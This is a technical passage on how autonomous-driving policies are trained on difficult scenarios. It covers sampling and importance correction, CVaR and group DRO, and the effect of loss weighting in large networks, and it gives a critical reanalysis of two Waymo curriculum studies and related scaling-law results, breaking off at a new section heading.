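After scoring their scenarios, developers have to decide how often the policy trains on each one. Training more often on hard scenarios can change which policy counts as best, unless the developers correct the loss for the sampling. With that correction, the sampling affects only how noisy training is.

### Sampling with and without correction

Write ℓ(θ, s) for the loss of a policy with parameters θ on scenario s, and p(s) for that scenario's share of ordinary driving. Training on the natural distribution minimises

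L_p(θ) = Σ p(s) ℓ(θ, s)

If developers draw scenarios with different frequencies q(s), training minimises

L_q(θ) = Σ q(s) ℓ(θ, s)

Oversampling hard scenarios changes the training objective. If a policy has to do worse on some scenarios to do better on others, oversampling makes it favour the hard ones.

Importance correction restores the original objective by multiplying each scenario's loss by p(s)/q(s), so that q cancels:

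Σ q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × ℓ(θ, s) = Σ p(s) ℓ(θ, s)

This correction works as long as q gives every naturally occurring scenario a nonzero probability. Suppose hard scenarios make up 1% of driving and developers raise them to 50% of training. The policy then trains on 50 times as many hard scenarios, but the correction multiplies the loss on each by 0.02 and the loss on each easy scenario by 1.98.

The remaining effect is on the variance of the gradient. Suppose the gradient from a hard example is typically ten times as large as the gradient from an easy one. The table gives the mean squared size of the corrected gradient from one example, in units of the squared easy gradient. This quantity equals the variance plus a constant.

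| Hard scenarios as a share of training | Mean squared size of the corrected gradient |
|---|---|
| 1% (natural) | 1.99 |
| 9% | 1.19 |
| 50% | 1.98 |
| 90% | 9.81 |

Moderate oversampling of hard examples makes training steadier. But when they make up 90% of the sample, each remaining easy example carries a weight of 9.9, which makes the gradient noisier than it would be without oversampling. The gradient is least noisy when the sampling probability q of each type of example is proportional to its natural probability p times the typical size of its gradient. Liu and Feng's much larger savings, described earlier, depend on the assumption that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average.

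Full correction therefore suits developers who want the best average performance and efficient training. Those who will accept a slightly worse average for fewer failures in hard scenarios are better off leaving out at least part of the correction.

### Partial correction

A common compromise is to multiply the loss by (p/q)^β, with β between 0 and 1. Setting β to 0 applies no correction, and setting it to 1 applies the full correction. A scenario's influence on the objective is proportional to p^β × q^(1−β). In the example where hard scenarios are raised from 1% to 50%, β = 0.5 gives them about 9% of the total weight.

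Weighting rare classes by the inverse square root of their frequency, without changing the sampling, gives the same 9%. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) note in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* that several earlier studies found this exponent of one half a robust choice in practice.

Bronstein and colleagues partly corrected for oversampling in the curriculum that samples by the policy's own loss. Every 1,000 steps, they averaged the loss in each tenth of the difficulty ranking and sampled that tenth in proportion to exp(γ × average loss), where a larger γ favours high losses more strongly. They used an exponential because their losses can be negative. To correct for the sampling, they multiplied each segment's loss by (0.1/q)^β, where 0.1 is the tenth's natural share of the data, q is its share of the samples, and β sets the strength of the correction. When the sampler draws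 75% of segments from the hardest tenth, full correction multiplies their loss by 0.13 and, if the other nine tenths share the rest equally, multiplies theirs by 3.6. At the stronger setting of γ, collisions were lowest with no correction.

### Objectives built around the worst cases

Instead of choosing by hand how often each scenario appears in training, developers can train the policy to minimize conditional value at risk (CVaR), which depends on the largest losses. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and Hu, 2026) describes CVaR as the expected loss in the upper tail of a distribution. With 1,000 equally likely scenarios and a tail of 1%, CVaR is the average of the ten largest losses. The loss at which the tail begins is called the value at risk.

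Training on CVaR with a tail of size α gives each scenario in the tail 1/α times its natural weight and gives all the others zero. The tail changes as the policy learns, so developers do not need a separate difficulty score. However, if the loss is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, a policy that crashes in 2% of scenarios has a 1% CVaR of 1, and halving its crash rate does not change that value. With a graded loss, such as impact speed, CVaR would fall if the remaining crashes became milder.

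The tail can also consist of possible outcomes within one scenario, because other road users are unpredictable. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) applies CVaR this way in a planner. At each moment, the planner ranks possible futures by how far the car would intrude on a safe distance, and penalises the average of the worst. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) uses reinforcement learning. Several networks predict the distribution of returns, and the policy learns to improve the lower tail of that distribution. A risk-averse policy like this may wait at a junction when pulling into a gap is usually safe but occasionally causes a crash. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) had already used this idea in simulated driving, with a level of caution that users could adjust after training. None of these methods makes rare scenarios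 more common in training, so a risk-averse policy may still have little experience of a child running into the road.

CVaR also discards most of the data. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a resulting problem called blindness to success. In its maze task, a guard may appear on the short path to the goal. The worst 5% of attempts are mostly those that met the guard or never reached the goal, so a method that learns only from them rarely learns from a safe arrival. The paper's remedy includes sampling the worst conditions more often, which puts some better attempts under those conditions into the batch.

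CVaR is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Here developers specify a set of plausible distributions and train the policy for whichever one is currently worst:

minimise over θ: max over Q in the set of Σ Q(s) ℓ(θ, s)

For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that makes no scenario more than 1/α times as likely as it naturally is. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that broad sets can lead to overly pessimistic models, because the training accounts for implausible distributions. Their method, group DRO, divides the data into known groups and minimises the average loss on the worst group. In driving, the groups might be merges, crossings and open road. Training against adversarial traffic has the same min-max form.

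Group DRO adjusts its weights during training. After each update, it multiplies each group's weight by exp(ν × loss), where ν is a small constant, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose an easy group has a loss of 0.1 and a hard group 0.6, both start with equal weight, and ν is 0.1. If the losses stayed the same, the hard group would have 92% of the weight after 50 updates. In practice its loss should fall, which slows the shift. If it can't fall, because the scenarios are unsolvable or their labels are wrong, the hard group keeps taking weight from the other groups.

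Fixed weights cannot always reproduce the robust solution. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist when the loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss is not convex. In their example with two data points, the robust solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst loss of 1.0.

### Weights in a network that fits everything

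The argument so far depends on the policy having to trade scenarios off against one another. If a network has enough parameters to fit every training example, giving some examples more weight may make little difference to the policy it has learned by the end of training. Fitting a straight line to points is similar. If three points do not lie on a line, their weights determine how far the fitted line misses each one, but a line fitted to two points goes through both whatever their weights.

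Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the networks' predictions showed no clear relation to them. For a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% is probably higher because it comes from majority votes over nine runs, but the weights clearly mattered little. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

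Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this finding theoretically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. When training can separate two classes completely, it moves towards the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Weights do not move that boundary, as Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, because giving an example a weight of three is equivalent to including three copies of it, and the copies occupy the same position as the original. The doubt about weighted losses therefore applies to oversampling too.

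Sagawa and colleagues had the same difficulty with group DRO. One of their tasks was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up 1,387 of 162,770 training examples. With standard settings, the networks classified nearly every training image correctly, which left group DRO almost nothing to improve. Accuracy in the worst group of test images was 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training. With a much stronger L2 penalty, it was 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% with ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues report no gain from group DRO without strong regularisation, but on a bird recognition task it outperformed ordinary training by 76.9% to 60.0% even with standard settings.

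They also tested simple oversampling, which draws equally from every group. The next table shows each method's worst-group accuracy after they tuned its L2 penalty and stopping point.

| Task | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

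Oversampling achieved most of the gain on the image tasks and none on the language task. Both methods lowered average accuracy by about 1 to 4 points.

Later theory extended the doubt to regression, which matters for driving because many policies output continuous speeds and positions. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that linear models and very wide networks trained with a squared loss reach essentially the same solution with or without reweighting. In a linear model, each update adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and only one solution reachable this way fits every example, so the weights affect only the path to it. The result also covers weights that change during training, as in DRO. Regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse.

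Wang and colleagues are more optimistic that weighting can work in classification. They attribute its weak effect to the usual loss, which shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident in a correct answer. With a loss that shrinks more slowly, the importance weights continue to affect what the network learns, and in their experiments test accuracy rose by up to 9% compared with the usual weighted loss. Changing how a classification loss shrinks would not solve the problem that Zhai and colleagues identify in regression. Regularisation is not dependable either. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, found that an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect with balanced classes but none with imbalanced ones.

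Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that weighting helps such networks by letting them learn rare classes faster. They trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under ordinary training, it had learned to distinguish the common digits by step 40 but began to distinguish the rare ones only around step 183. With weighting, it improved on both at similar rates and had learned the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, if common classes have R times as many examples, the rare ones take about √R times as long to learn, and suitable weights remove most of this delay. Weighting loses its advantage if training continues until the network fits all the training data.

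Whether driving policies fit every training example depends on the amount of data. Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that, with about 500,000 hours of driving data, performance was still improving predictably as computation increased, which suggests that the networks were far from fitting every example. In *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025), by contrast, doubling the parameters of an already large motion model improved training accuracy by only 2% and produced signs of overfitting even on the largest dataset.

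The doubt probably matters least when developers train on a large fleet's recordings for a few passes, and most when they fine-tune a large network repeatedly on a few thousand hard scenes. In practice, training also tends to stop early. Bronstein and colleagues, for example, kept the version of each policy that had the fewest collisions and road departures on validation segments. The theory fits reinforcement learning less well, because the policy's own actions keep changing the training data.

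### Fixed weights, schedules and hard cases only

Training only on hard cases differs from weighting because it removes the easy examples. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class changed their networks' predictions, even though weighting had not. Fixed weights keep some easy driving and the same objective throughout training, while a schedule starts with broad coverage and shifts the objective towards hard cases.

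Bronstein and colleagues tried all three on their ten difficulty groups. One curriculum used only the hardest tenth. Another sampled each tenth in proportion to its range of scores, which gave 57% of samples to the hardest tenth and 2% to the easiest. The third used a geometric schedule, in which the weight of group k at step t is

w_k(t) = (1 − m_k) × 0.999975^t + m_k

where m_k is the group's mean difficulty score. Dividing each weight by the sum of all ten gives the sampling probabilities. The mean scores run from 0.013 in the easiest tenth to 0.573 in the hardest and add up to 1.613. All weights start at 1, and each moves towards its own mean score, covering half the remaining distance about every 27,700 steps.

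At step 100,000, for example, 0.999975^t is 0.082. The hardest tenth then has a weight of 0.427 × 0.082 + 0.573 = 0.608, and the easiest tenth has a weight of 0.987 × 0.082 + 0.013 = 0.094. The ten weights sum to 2.30, so the hardest tenth has 26.4% of the total weight and the easiest has 4.1%.

| Training step | Share of hardest tenth | Share of easiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
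| 50,000 | 17.3% | 7.4% |
| 100,000 | 26.4% | 4.1% |
| 150,000 | 32.2% | 2.0% |
| 200,000 (end of training) | 34.5% | 1.2% |
| Limit | 35.5% | 0.8% |

The hardest tenth's share grows even though its weight falls, because the other weights fall further. In the limit, only the three hardest tenths have more than their natural 10% share.

Averaged over the whole run, the schedule draws about 25% of its samples from the hardest tenth and 5% from the easiest. The fixed curriculum is much more skewed, at 57% and 2%, so comparing the two cannot show whether the order of training matters. That would require a fixed curriculum with the schedule's average shares, which Bronstein and colleagues do not report.

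In theory, a schedule that moves from natural sampling to hard cases may or may not improve performance on those cases, depending on whether the policy can fit all the training data. If it cannot, the last phase of training has the most influence on which cases the policy fits best, so ending with hard cases will favour them. If it can, the benefit of weighting comes early in training, when this schedule is still close to natural sampling, so the schedule may help little.

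### How ordinary driving gets worse

The simplest cause is too few easy examples. A steep curriculum nearly removes the uneventful segments that teach a policy to hold a lane and follow a route. This damage can be hard to see in overall figures. Ionescu and Hernandez (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied 3,000 simulated datasets unrelated to driving. They found that reweighting made the rates of missed cases more equal between groups, partly by increasing misses in the group where cases were more common. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

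The remedy is to guarantee easy cases a minimum share of training samples. Developers can draw 80% of samples from the curriculum and 20% from the natural distribution, so that each difficulty tenth supplies at least 2% of the total. If they also use importance correction, this mix limits each example's weight to 5, because its sampling probability q is always at least a fifth of its natural probability p. Bronstein and colleagues reserved a small probability for groups their adaptive sampler had recently missed, and in a separate variant they combined the hardest tenth with the easiest.

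A policy can also become too cautious even when it sees plenty of easy driving. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind one parked van in 1,000, and the curriculum oversamples those cases a hundredfold. In training, a pedestrian then appears at about one van in 11. If the penalty for a crash is 500 times the penalty for slowing down, the expected penalty for driving past at normal speed is half that of slowing down on the road, but about 45 times that of slowing down in training. The policy therefore learns to slow for every van, which is optimal for the objective it was trained on. Optimizing CVaR has a similar effect because it counts only the worst outcomes, which rarely include time lost in uneventful scenarios.

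The usual remedy is a progress reward, which discourages needless slowing by rewarding the policy for distance covered. It is imprecise, because the curriculum exaggerates some dangers more than others and the same reward has to offset them all. If the reward is too small, the policy still slows needlessly, and if it is too large, the policy drives into gaps it should avoid. Importance correction addresses the exaggerated frequencies directly but gives up the extra emphasis on hard cases.

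A policy that already drives well can forget ordinary driving when developers train it further on hard scenarios alone. Each update changes parameters that the policy also uses in ordinary traffic, and the training data has no ordinary examples to correct those changes. Xu and colleagues recommend recording which data went into each version of a model, so that developers can trace a decline in performance to the change that caused it.

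To prevent forgetting, developers can replay ordinary data by including some in every batch, or they can add a penalty for leaving the original policy:

loss = loss on hard scenarios + λ × distance between the new and original policies

The distance measures how differently the two policies would act in the same situation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Replay needs the original data or something similar, whereas the penalty needs only a copy of the original policy. But the penalty also preserves the original policy's mistakes. Applying it in the hard scenarios hinders the changes developers are training for, so measuring the distance on ordinary scenes is better.

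## Training on difficult recorded driving

Two Waymo studies from 2022 provided the early evidence that training on difficult recordings makes a driving policy safer. Bronstein and colleagues changed only the policy's training data. Lu and colleagues changed both the data and the learning method, and their main result measures the effect of the method.

### One policy, eight training sets

Bronstein and colleagues combined behavioural cloning with model-based generative adversarial imitation learning (MGAIL). In MGAIL, the policy drives in simulation while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's driving from recorded expert driving. The policy is trained to make the two harder to distinguish. Because this training includes the results of the policy's own driving, it reduces covariate shift. The policy's worst-case error grows linearly with the length of the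 drive, whereas the worst-case error of behavioural cloning grows quadratically.

The training data covered more than 14,000 hours of fleet driving, cut into over 5 million ten-second segments. Bronstein and colleagues tested three curricula that each used a tenth of this data. One used only the hardest tenth, one favoured hard segments with fixed weights, and one moved gradually towards hard segments on a geometric schedule. For comparison, they trained the same policy on all the segments, on a random tenth, and on the easiest tenth. They also tried the hardest 1% alone and the hardest and easiest tenths together. They trained each variant ten times, for 200,000 steps per run.

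The main test used 20,000 segments sampled uniformly from the logs, with other road users repeating their recorded movements. The policy chooses its actions partly at random, so each trained policy drove every segment 16 times. The table gives the average over the ten training runs and its standard error, in percent. A route failure means the car left the road it was supposed to follow, and the "any failure" column gives the share of drives with at least one of the three faults.

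| Training data | Collision | Off road | Route failure | Any failure | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1.46 ± 0.09 | 0.73 ± 0.07 | 1.38 ± 0.13 | 3.33 ± 0.20 | 81.2 ± 0.4 |
| Random 10% | 1.50 ± 0.09 | 0.67 ± 0.06 | 1.34 ± 0.06 | 3.28 ± 0.13 | 81.1 ± 0.4 |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15 ± 0.11 | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 1.14 ± 0.05 | 5.91 ± 0.13 | 81.9 ± 0.4 |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23 ± 0.09 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 1.33 ± 0.06 | 3.10 ± 0.10 | 78.0 ± 1.3 |
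| Fixed weights | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 0.75 ± 0.07 | 1.35 ± 0.09 | 3.07 ± 0.17 | 80.7 ± 0.7 |
| Geometric schedule | 1.25 ± 0.04 | 0.74 ± 0.10 | 1.19 ± 0.07 | 2.92 ± 0.11 | 80.5 ± 0.4 |
| Hardest 1% | 1.39 ± 0.06 | 0.99 ± 0.11 | 1.53 ± 0.08 | 3.66 ± 0.13 | 79.4 ± 1.2 |
| Hardest 10% and easiest 10% | 1.28 ± 0.07 | 0.65 ± 0.06 | 1.18 ± 0.06 | 2.94 ± 0.12 | 80.0 ± 0.8 |

Training on all the segments was not measurably better than training on a random tenth of them. Both policies had the same network and the same number of training steps, so more ordinary driving might still help a larger network or one trained for longer.

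The policy trained on the easiest tenth collided almost three times as often as the policies trained on natural samples, but it had the lowest route failure rate of the eight. Bronstein and colleagues think it learned to follow the route at the expense of safety, because the easiest segments are mostly things like empty one-lane roads.

They also compared results by difficulty, using a second test set of 10,000 segments from the top 1% of scores. On those segments and on the hardest tenth, the policies trained with fixed weights or on the hardest tenth alone had much lower collision and overall failure rates than the policy trained on a random tenth. On easy segments, they did no better than that policy, and sometimes worse, and were especially prone to leaving the route or the road. The geometric schedule improved results less on the hardest segments but maintained performance on the easy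 ones, so it had the lowest overall failure rate of the three curricula.

Adding the easiest tenth to the hardest tenth worked about as well as the schedule, with 2.94% of runs failing compared with 2.92%. This suggests that keeping some easy driving in the training set matters more than the order in which the policy sees it, although the mixture used twice as much data, which confounds the comparison.

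### Are the headline gains real?

According to the paper's abstract, prioritising difficult segments reduces collisions by 15% and increases route adherence by 14% compared with training on all the data. These figures match the results for the geometric schedule. However, the 14% is the reduction in route failures, which fell from 1.38% to 1.19%, while adherence rose from 98.62% to 98.81%.

The reduction in collisions is 0.21 percentage points, about 2.1 times the standard error of the difference. With ten runs per variant, the usual 5% significance threshold is about 2.2 standard errors, so this result narrowly misses it. The reduction in route failures is only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

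The evidence for fewer collisions is stronger when the curricula are pooled. The three main curricula have an average collision rate of 1.22%, compared with 1.48% for the two policies trained on natural samples, a difference of about 3.4 standard errors. Oversampling hard segments therefore probably reduced collisions in this simulator by roughly a sixth, but the study provides no good evidence that it improved route following.

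### Sampling by the policy's own loss

The paper's strongest result is in its appendix, where Bronstein and colleagues tested the adaptive sampler described in the previous section, which draws more from the difficulty groups with the highest current loss. They varied how strongly it favours those groups and how much importance correction they applied. The table shows the collision rates on the full test set. Training on a random tenth of the data gave a rate of 1.50%.

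| Sampler | No correction | Partial correction (β = 0.5) | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (γ = 0.1) | 1.32% | 1.39% | 1.63% |
| Strong (γ = 1) | 1.06% | 1.47% | 1.99% |

Collisions fell by 29% with strong sampling and no correction, a difference of more than four standard errors. This was the best of the 15 adaptive settings in the paper, so it will look good partly by luck, but luck alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The policy's route progress was 81.2%, the same as without a curriculum, so it did not avoid collisions by driving less far.

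Full correction restores the natural training objective, so it should return the collision rate to about 1.50%. With the strong sampler, it instead made collisions a third more common, probably because large corrections to rarely sampled easy segments added noise. These results also suggest that the policy was not fitting every training example. If it had been, the sampling and the correction should have mattered less.

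The other nine adaptive settings used distributionally robust optimisation, which lets the loss weights depart from the exact correction. A small departure with mild sampling gave the lowest overall failure rate in the paper, 2.83%. The largest departure with strong sampling gave 5.14%, which is worse than using no curriculum. So although an adaptive curriculum removes the need to set sampling weights by hand, its own settings need tuning.

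### A test with reactive traffic

All of these results come from log replay, so Bronstein and colleagues also ran a test in which a separately trained imitation policy controlled some of the other vehicles, allowing them to respond to the policy being tested. This test compared only two variants and used only segments with at least eight vehicles that the imitation policy could control.

| In reactive traffic | Random 10% | Fixed weights |
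|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1.47% | 1.16% |
| Off road | 0.67% | 0.29% |
| Route failure | 1.03% | 0.78% |
| Any failure | 3.05% | 2.13% |
| Route progress | 84.6% | 75.5% |

After the change of traffic, the policy trained with fixed weights still had 21% fewer collisions. But it also covered 9 percentage points less of the route, compared with half a point less under log replay, so part of its safety may come from driving more slowly or waiting longer. Per unit of distance, its collision rate was only about 12% lower. This correction is crude because a car can also be hit while it waits. A fair comparison would need two policies that make similar progress.

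Bronstein and colleagues say that the difference in progress needs more investigation. They also conclude that their policies perform better in more realistic traffic, because most failure rates were lower than in the main test. However, the two tests used different segments, and the paper gives no log-replay results for the smaller set, so the effect of the traffic model is unknown.

### Adding a reward

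Lu and colleagues used the same difficulty model on Waymo recordings from San Francisco. They compared four ways of training a policy:

- Behavioural cloning copies the recorded actions.
- MGAIL imitates in closed loop, as in the first study.
- Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a form of reinforcement learning. One network, the critic, learns to predict the return from each action, and the policy shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.
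- BC-SAC, their own method, combines SAC with behavioural cloning.

BC-SAC maximises a weighted sum of expected return and the log-probability that the policy gives to the expert's actions:

expected return + λ × average of log π(a | s) over recorded states s and actions a

The reward has two parts. The collision part is zero until the car comes within a metre of another vehicle, and then becomes more negative as the gap closes. The other part works the same way near the road edge.

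Lu and colleagues trained each method on all segments (6.4 million), on the hardest 10% (400,000) and on the hardest 1% (40,000), with three runs each. They counted a collision or leaving the road as a failure.

| Method | Trained on | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest half | Failures, full test set | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | All | 9.74% | 5.14% | 4.35% | 99.0% |
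| | Hardest 10% | 5.79% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| | Hardest 1% | 7.66% | 6.63% | 6.85% | 94.1% |
| MGAIL | All | 7.28% | 3.40% | 2.48% | 99.6% |
| | Hardest 10% | 4.21% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| | Hardest 1% | 4.24% | 2.74% | 3.79% | 93.1% |
| SAC | All | 5.29% | 4.12% | 6.66% | 77.8% |
| | Hardest 10% | 4.33% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| | Hardest 1% | 4.15% | 3.46% | 5.98% | 75.6% |
| BC-SAC | All | 3.72% | 2.64% | 3.35% | 95.3% |
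| | Hardest 10% | 2.59% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 87.6% |
| | Hardest 1% | 3.61% | 2.69% | 3.38% | 75.0% |

The headline result is a reduction of more than 38% in failures on the hardest 1% of scenarios, from 4.21% with MGAIL to 2.59% with BC-SAC. Both policies trained on the hardest tenth, so the reduction measures the benefit of adding a reward, not the benefit of difficult training data.

With the method held fixed, training on the hardest tenth of the data instead of all of it reduced failures on the hardest 1% of scenarios by 41% for behavioural cloning, 42% for MGAIL, 18% for SAC and 30% for BC-SAC. For an imitation policy, changing the data reduced failures about as much as changing the method.

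The evidence for the data effect is also firmer. With only three runs per variant, a difference has to be roughly three standard errors to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. Based on the spread between runs, the improvement from harder data is about 7 standard errors for behavioural cloning, 4 for MGAIL and 2.8 for BC-SAC. The headline difference between the two methods is also 2.8 standard errors. The hardest slice has only about 1,200 segments, so the headline 38% reduction is a drop from roughly 51 failures to 31.

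Differences in when the driving was recorded could also contribute to the data effect. Lu and colleagues took the hard subsets from a chronologically separate set of 4 million segments, so the policies trained on hard data may have trained on recordings made closer in time to the hard test slices.

### The cost on ordinary driving

The improvement on the hardest 1% did not always carry over to the full test set. MGAIL's failure rate on the full set barely changed, from 2.48% to 2.45%, although its rate on the hardest half fell from 3.40% to 2.20%. If the hardest half is representative of the harder half of the full test set, MGAIL's failure rate on the easier half must have risen from about 1.6% to about 2.7%. This is a rough estimate because the two test sets are separate samples, but it agrees with what Bronstein and colleagues measured directly.

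By the same calculation, BC-SAC trained on the hardest tenth would fail on about 3.9% of the easier half, more often than on the hardest 1%. One possible explanation for this strange result is that the difficulty model learned from the failures of other planners, and a policy trained partly on a reward may fail in different scenarios. Another is that the full test set differs from the slices in some way that the paper does not describe. On the full test set, MGAIL had the lowest failure rate of the four methods, although its lead over BC-SAC is within the noise.

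Route progress fell for all four methods when they trained on the hardest tenth. BC-SAC's fell from 95.3% to 87.6%, though the first figure is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points across the three runs. Progress probably fell partly because the reward did not include it. In a smaller experiment, Lu and colleagues found that adding a small reward for progress increased it considerably without much loss of safety, but a large one made the policy less safe.

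### Why the hardest 1% did worse

Training on the hardest 1% of the data did not give the best results in either study. Bronstein and colleagues found an overall failure rate of 3.66% with the hardest 1%, compared with 3.10% with the hardest 10%. In the second study, behavioural cloning got worse everywhere, and its failure rate on the full test set nearly doubled, from 3.64% to 6.85%.

The simplest explanation is that the hardest 1% has only a tenth as many segments as the hardest 10%, and Lu and colleagues point out that imitation needs large amounts of data to infer how people prefer to drive. Methods that practise in simulation depend less on the number of recordings, since they can attempt each one many times and learn from different mistakes. MGAIL and SAC did about as well on the hardest slice after training on the hardest 1% as after training on the hardest 10%, but MGAIL did worse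 in ordinary driving, where its failure rate rose from 2.45% to 3.79%.

The second explanation is that the hardest 1% contains too little ordinary driving. A third is that faulty recordings may be more common among the highest-ranked segments. Separating these causes would require a policy trained on 40,000 segments chosen at random from the hardest tenth or from all the data, which neither paper reports. It seems likely that the best cut-off depends on how much data a developer has and that 10% is not a general rule.

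### What log replay and one fleet leave open

Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of BC-SAC and 40 of MGAIL to see what went wrong.

| Type of failure | BC-SAC | MGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped an object while passing | 8 | 16 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Left the road | 2 | 8 |
| Ran a red light and collided | 1 | 2 |
| Strayed into another lane and collided | 7 | 0 |
| Hit by a replayed road user after departing from the recording | 15 | 6 |

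More than a third of BC-SAC's failures were collisions in which a replayed road user ran into it. If the sample is typical of the hardest 1%, excluding such collisions would lower BC-SAC's failure rate there to about 1.6% and MGAIL's to about 3.6%, and BC-SAC's advantage would grow from 38% to 55%. But not all of these collisions are artefacts, because a real driver can also rear-end a car that hesitates in a junction. BC-SAC covers less distance than the recorded driver, so it often blocks the traffic behind it. Only a test with realistic reactive traffic could show how many of the 15 collisions a human driver would have avoided. The seven lane violations are a clearer fault, and MGAIL had none.

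The second study is also not an independent replication of the first. Both come from Waymo, share two authors, and use the same difficulty model. If that model misses some kinds of difficult driving, both curricula will miss them too. Some of their measurements also differ in ways that are hard to explain. MGAIL trained on all segments covers 81% of the expert's distance in the first study and 99.6% in the second, so route progress can't be reliably compared across the two.

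These policies are far less safe than any system a company could deploy without a driver. A collision rate of 1.46% per ten-second segment is about one collision every 11 minutes. The geometric schedule extends this to 13 minutes and the best adaptive sampler to 16. BC-SAC, trained on the hardest tenth, collides or leaves the road about every six minutes. Some of these failures are artefacts of simulation, but the gap is so large that a deployed system's remaining failures are likely to be of a different kind. A curriculum that removes a quarter of a weak policy's mistakes may remove a larger or smaller share of a strong policy's mistakes.

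### Does more data help after all?

Later work qualifies the finding that extra ordinary data made no difference. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo trained networks of 900,000 to 118 million parameters on samples from 447,000 hours of driving. Closed-loop failures fell as a power law in computation, provided that the network and the dataset grew together. For each tenfold increase in computation, the best network was about 4.3 times larger and the best dataset about 2.8 times larger. Bronstein and colleagues increased the data tenfold without enlarging the network or training for more steps, so the two results are compatible.

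Unlike the 2022 studies, the scaling study also controlled for caution, so a policy could not look safer just by driving slowly. Before comparing policies, its researchers tuned them all to have about the same ratio between how often they made much more progress than the human driver and how often they made much less. A policy also failed a scenario if it drove a much shorter distance than the human.

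The scaling study reports that the best driving networks are about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of computation. Its researchers suggest that a driving network needs more examples to capture less common behaviour, and that better sampling might reduce the number needed. The study does not test whether difficult data is more useful for training than ordinary data.

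Other companies have found similar trends with policies that drive from camera images. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained on between 16 and 8,192 hours of NVIDIA's recordings. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) summarises their results as roughly log-linear gains in both open and closed loop, so each doubling of the data adds about the same improvement. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 hours helps about as much as going from 16 to 32. Naumann and colleagues kept the mix of driving conditions constant at every size and did not look for the most valuable segments, but such diminishing returns are why developers want to choose their data.

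### Adding rare manoeuvres on purpose

*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested that choice more directly with data from Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker. The dataset has 4 million demonstrations in 23 scenario types. In open loop, the distance between the policy's planned path and the human's fell steadily, by about 12% for each doubling of the data. In closed loop, the safety score rose quickly at first, but its growth slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the mix of scenarios had become more important than the total number of demonstrations.

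To check, they added examples of two rare types on which the policy did badly, while keeping the total at 2 million. Judging by their labels, one is a lane change towards a side road and the other is a merge from a side road onto a main road.

| Scenario type | Examples in training | Open-loop error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| Lane change | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| Lane change | 21,836 | 0.529 |
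| Merge | 643 | 0.786 |
| Merge | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| Merge | 2,569 | 0.593 |

Roughly quadrupling the examples of each manoeuvre cut the error by a third for the lane change and a quarter for the merge. Based on the overall trend, quadrupling the whole dataset would cut the average error by about 23%, but would require 6 million extra examples. Targeted collection achieved a similar gain on these two manoeuvres with about 17,000 and 2,000 extra examples.

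*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites this experiment as showing that adding rare scenarios is more effective than random sampling. That holds only for open-loop error on the two chosen scenario types. Zheng and colleagues did not test the targeted policies in closed loop, so the experiment does not show that those policies crash less.

Another of their experiments supports training on broad data. They removed two scenario types from training, including steering around an obstacle on a highway. With 50,000 demonstrations, the policy did worse on the missing types than on similar ones it had trained on, but most of the gap closed with 2 million. The policy could apparently combine highway driving with what it had learned about passing obstacles at low speed. Some rare scenarios may therefore need no special data collection if their components are common.

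### Choosing clips by difficulty, uncertainty or variety

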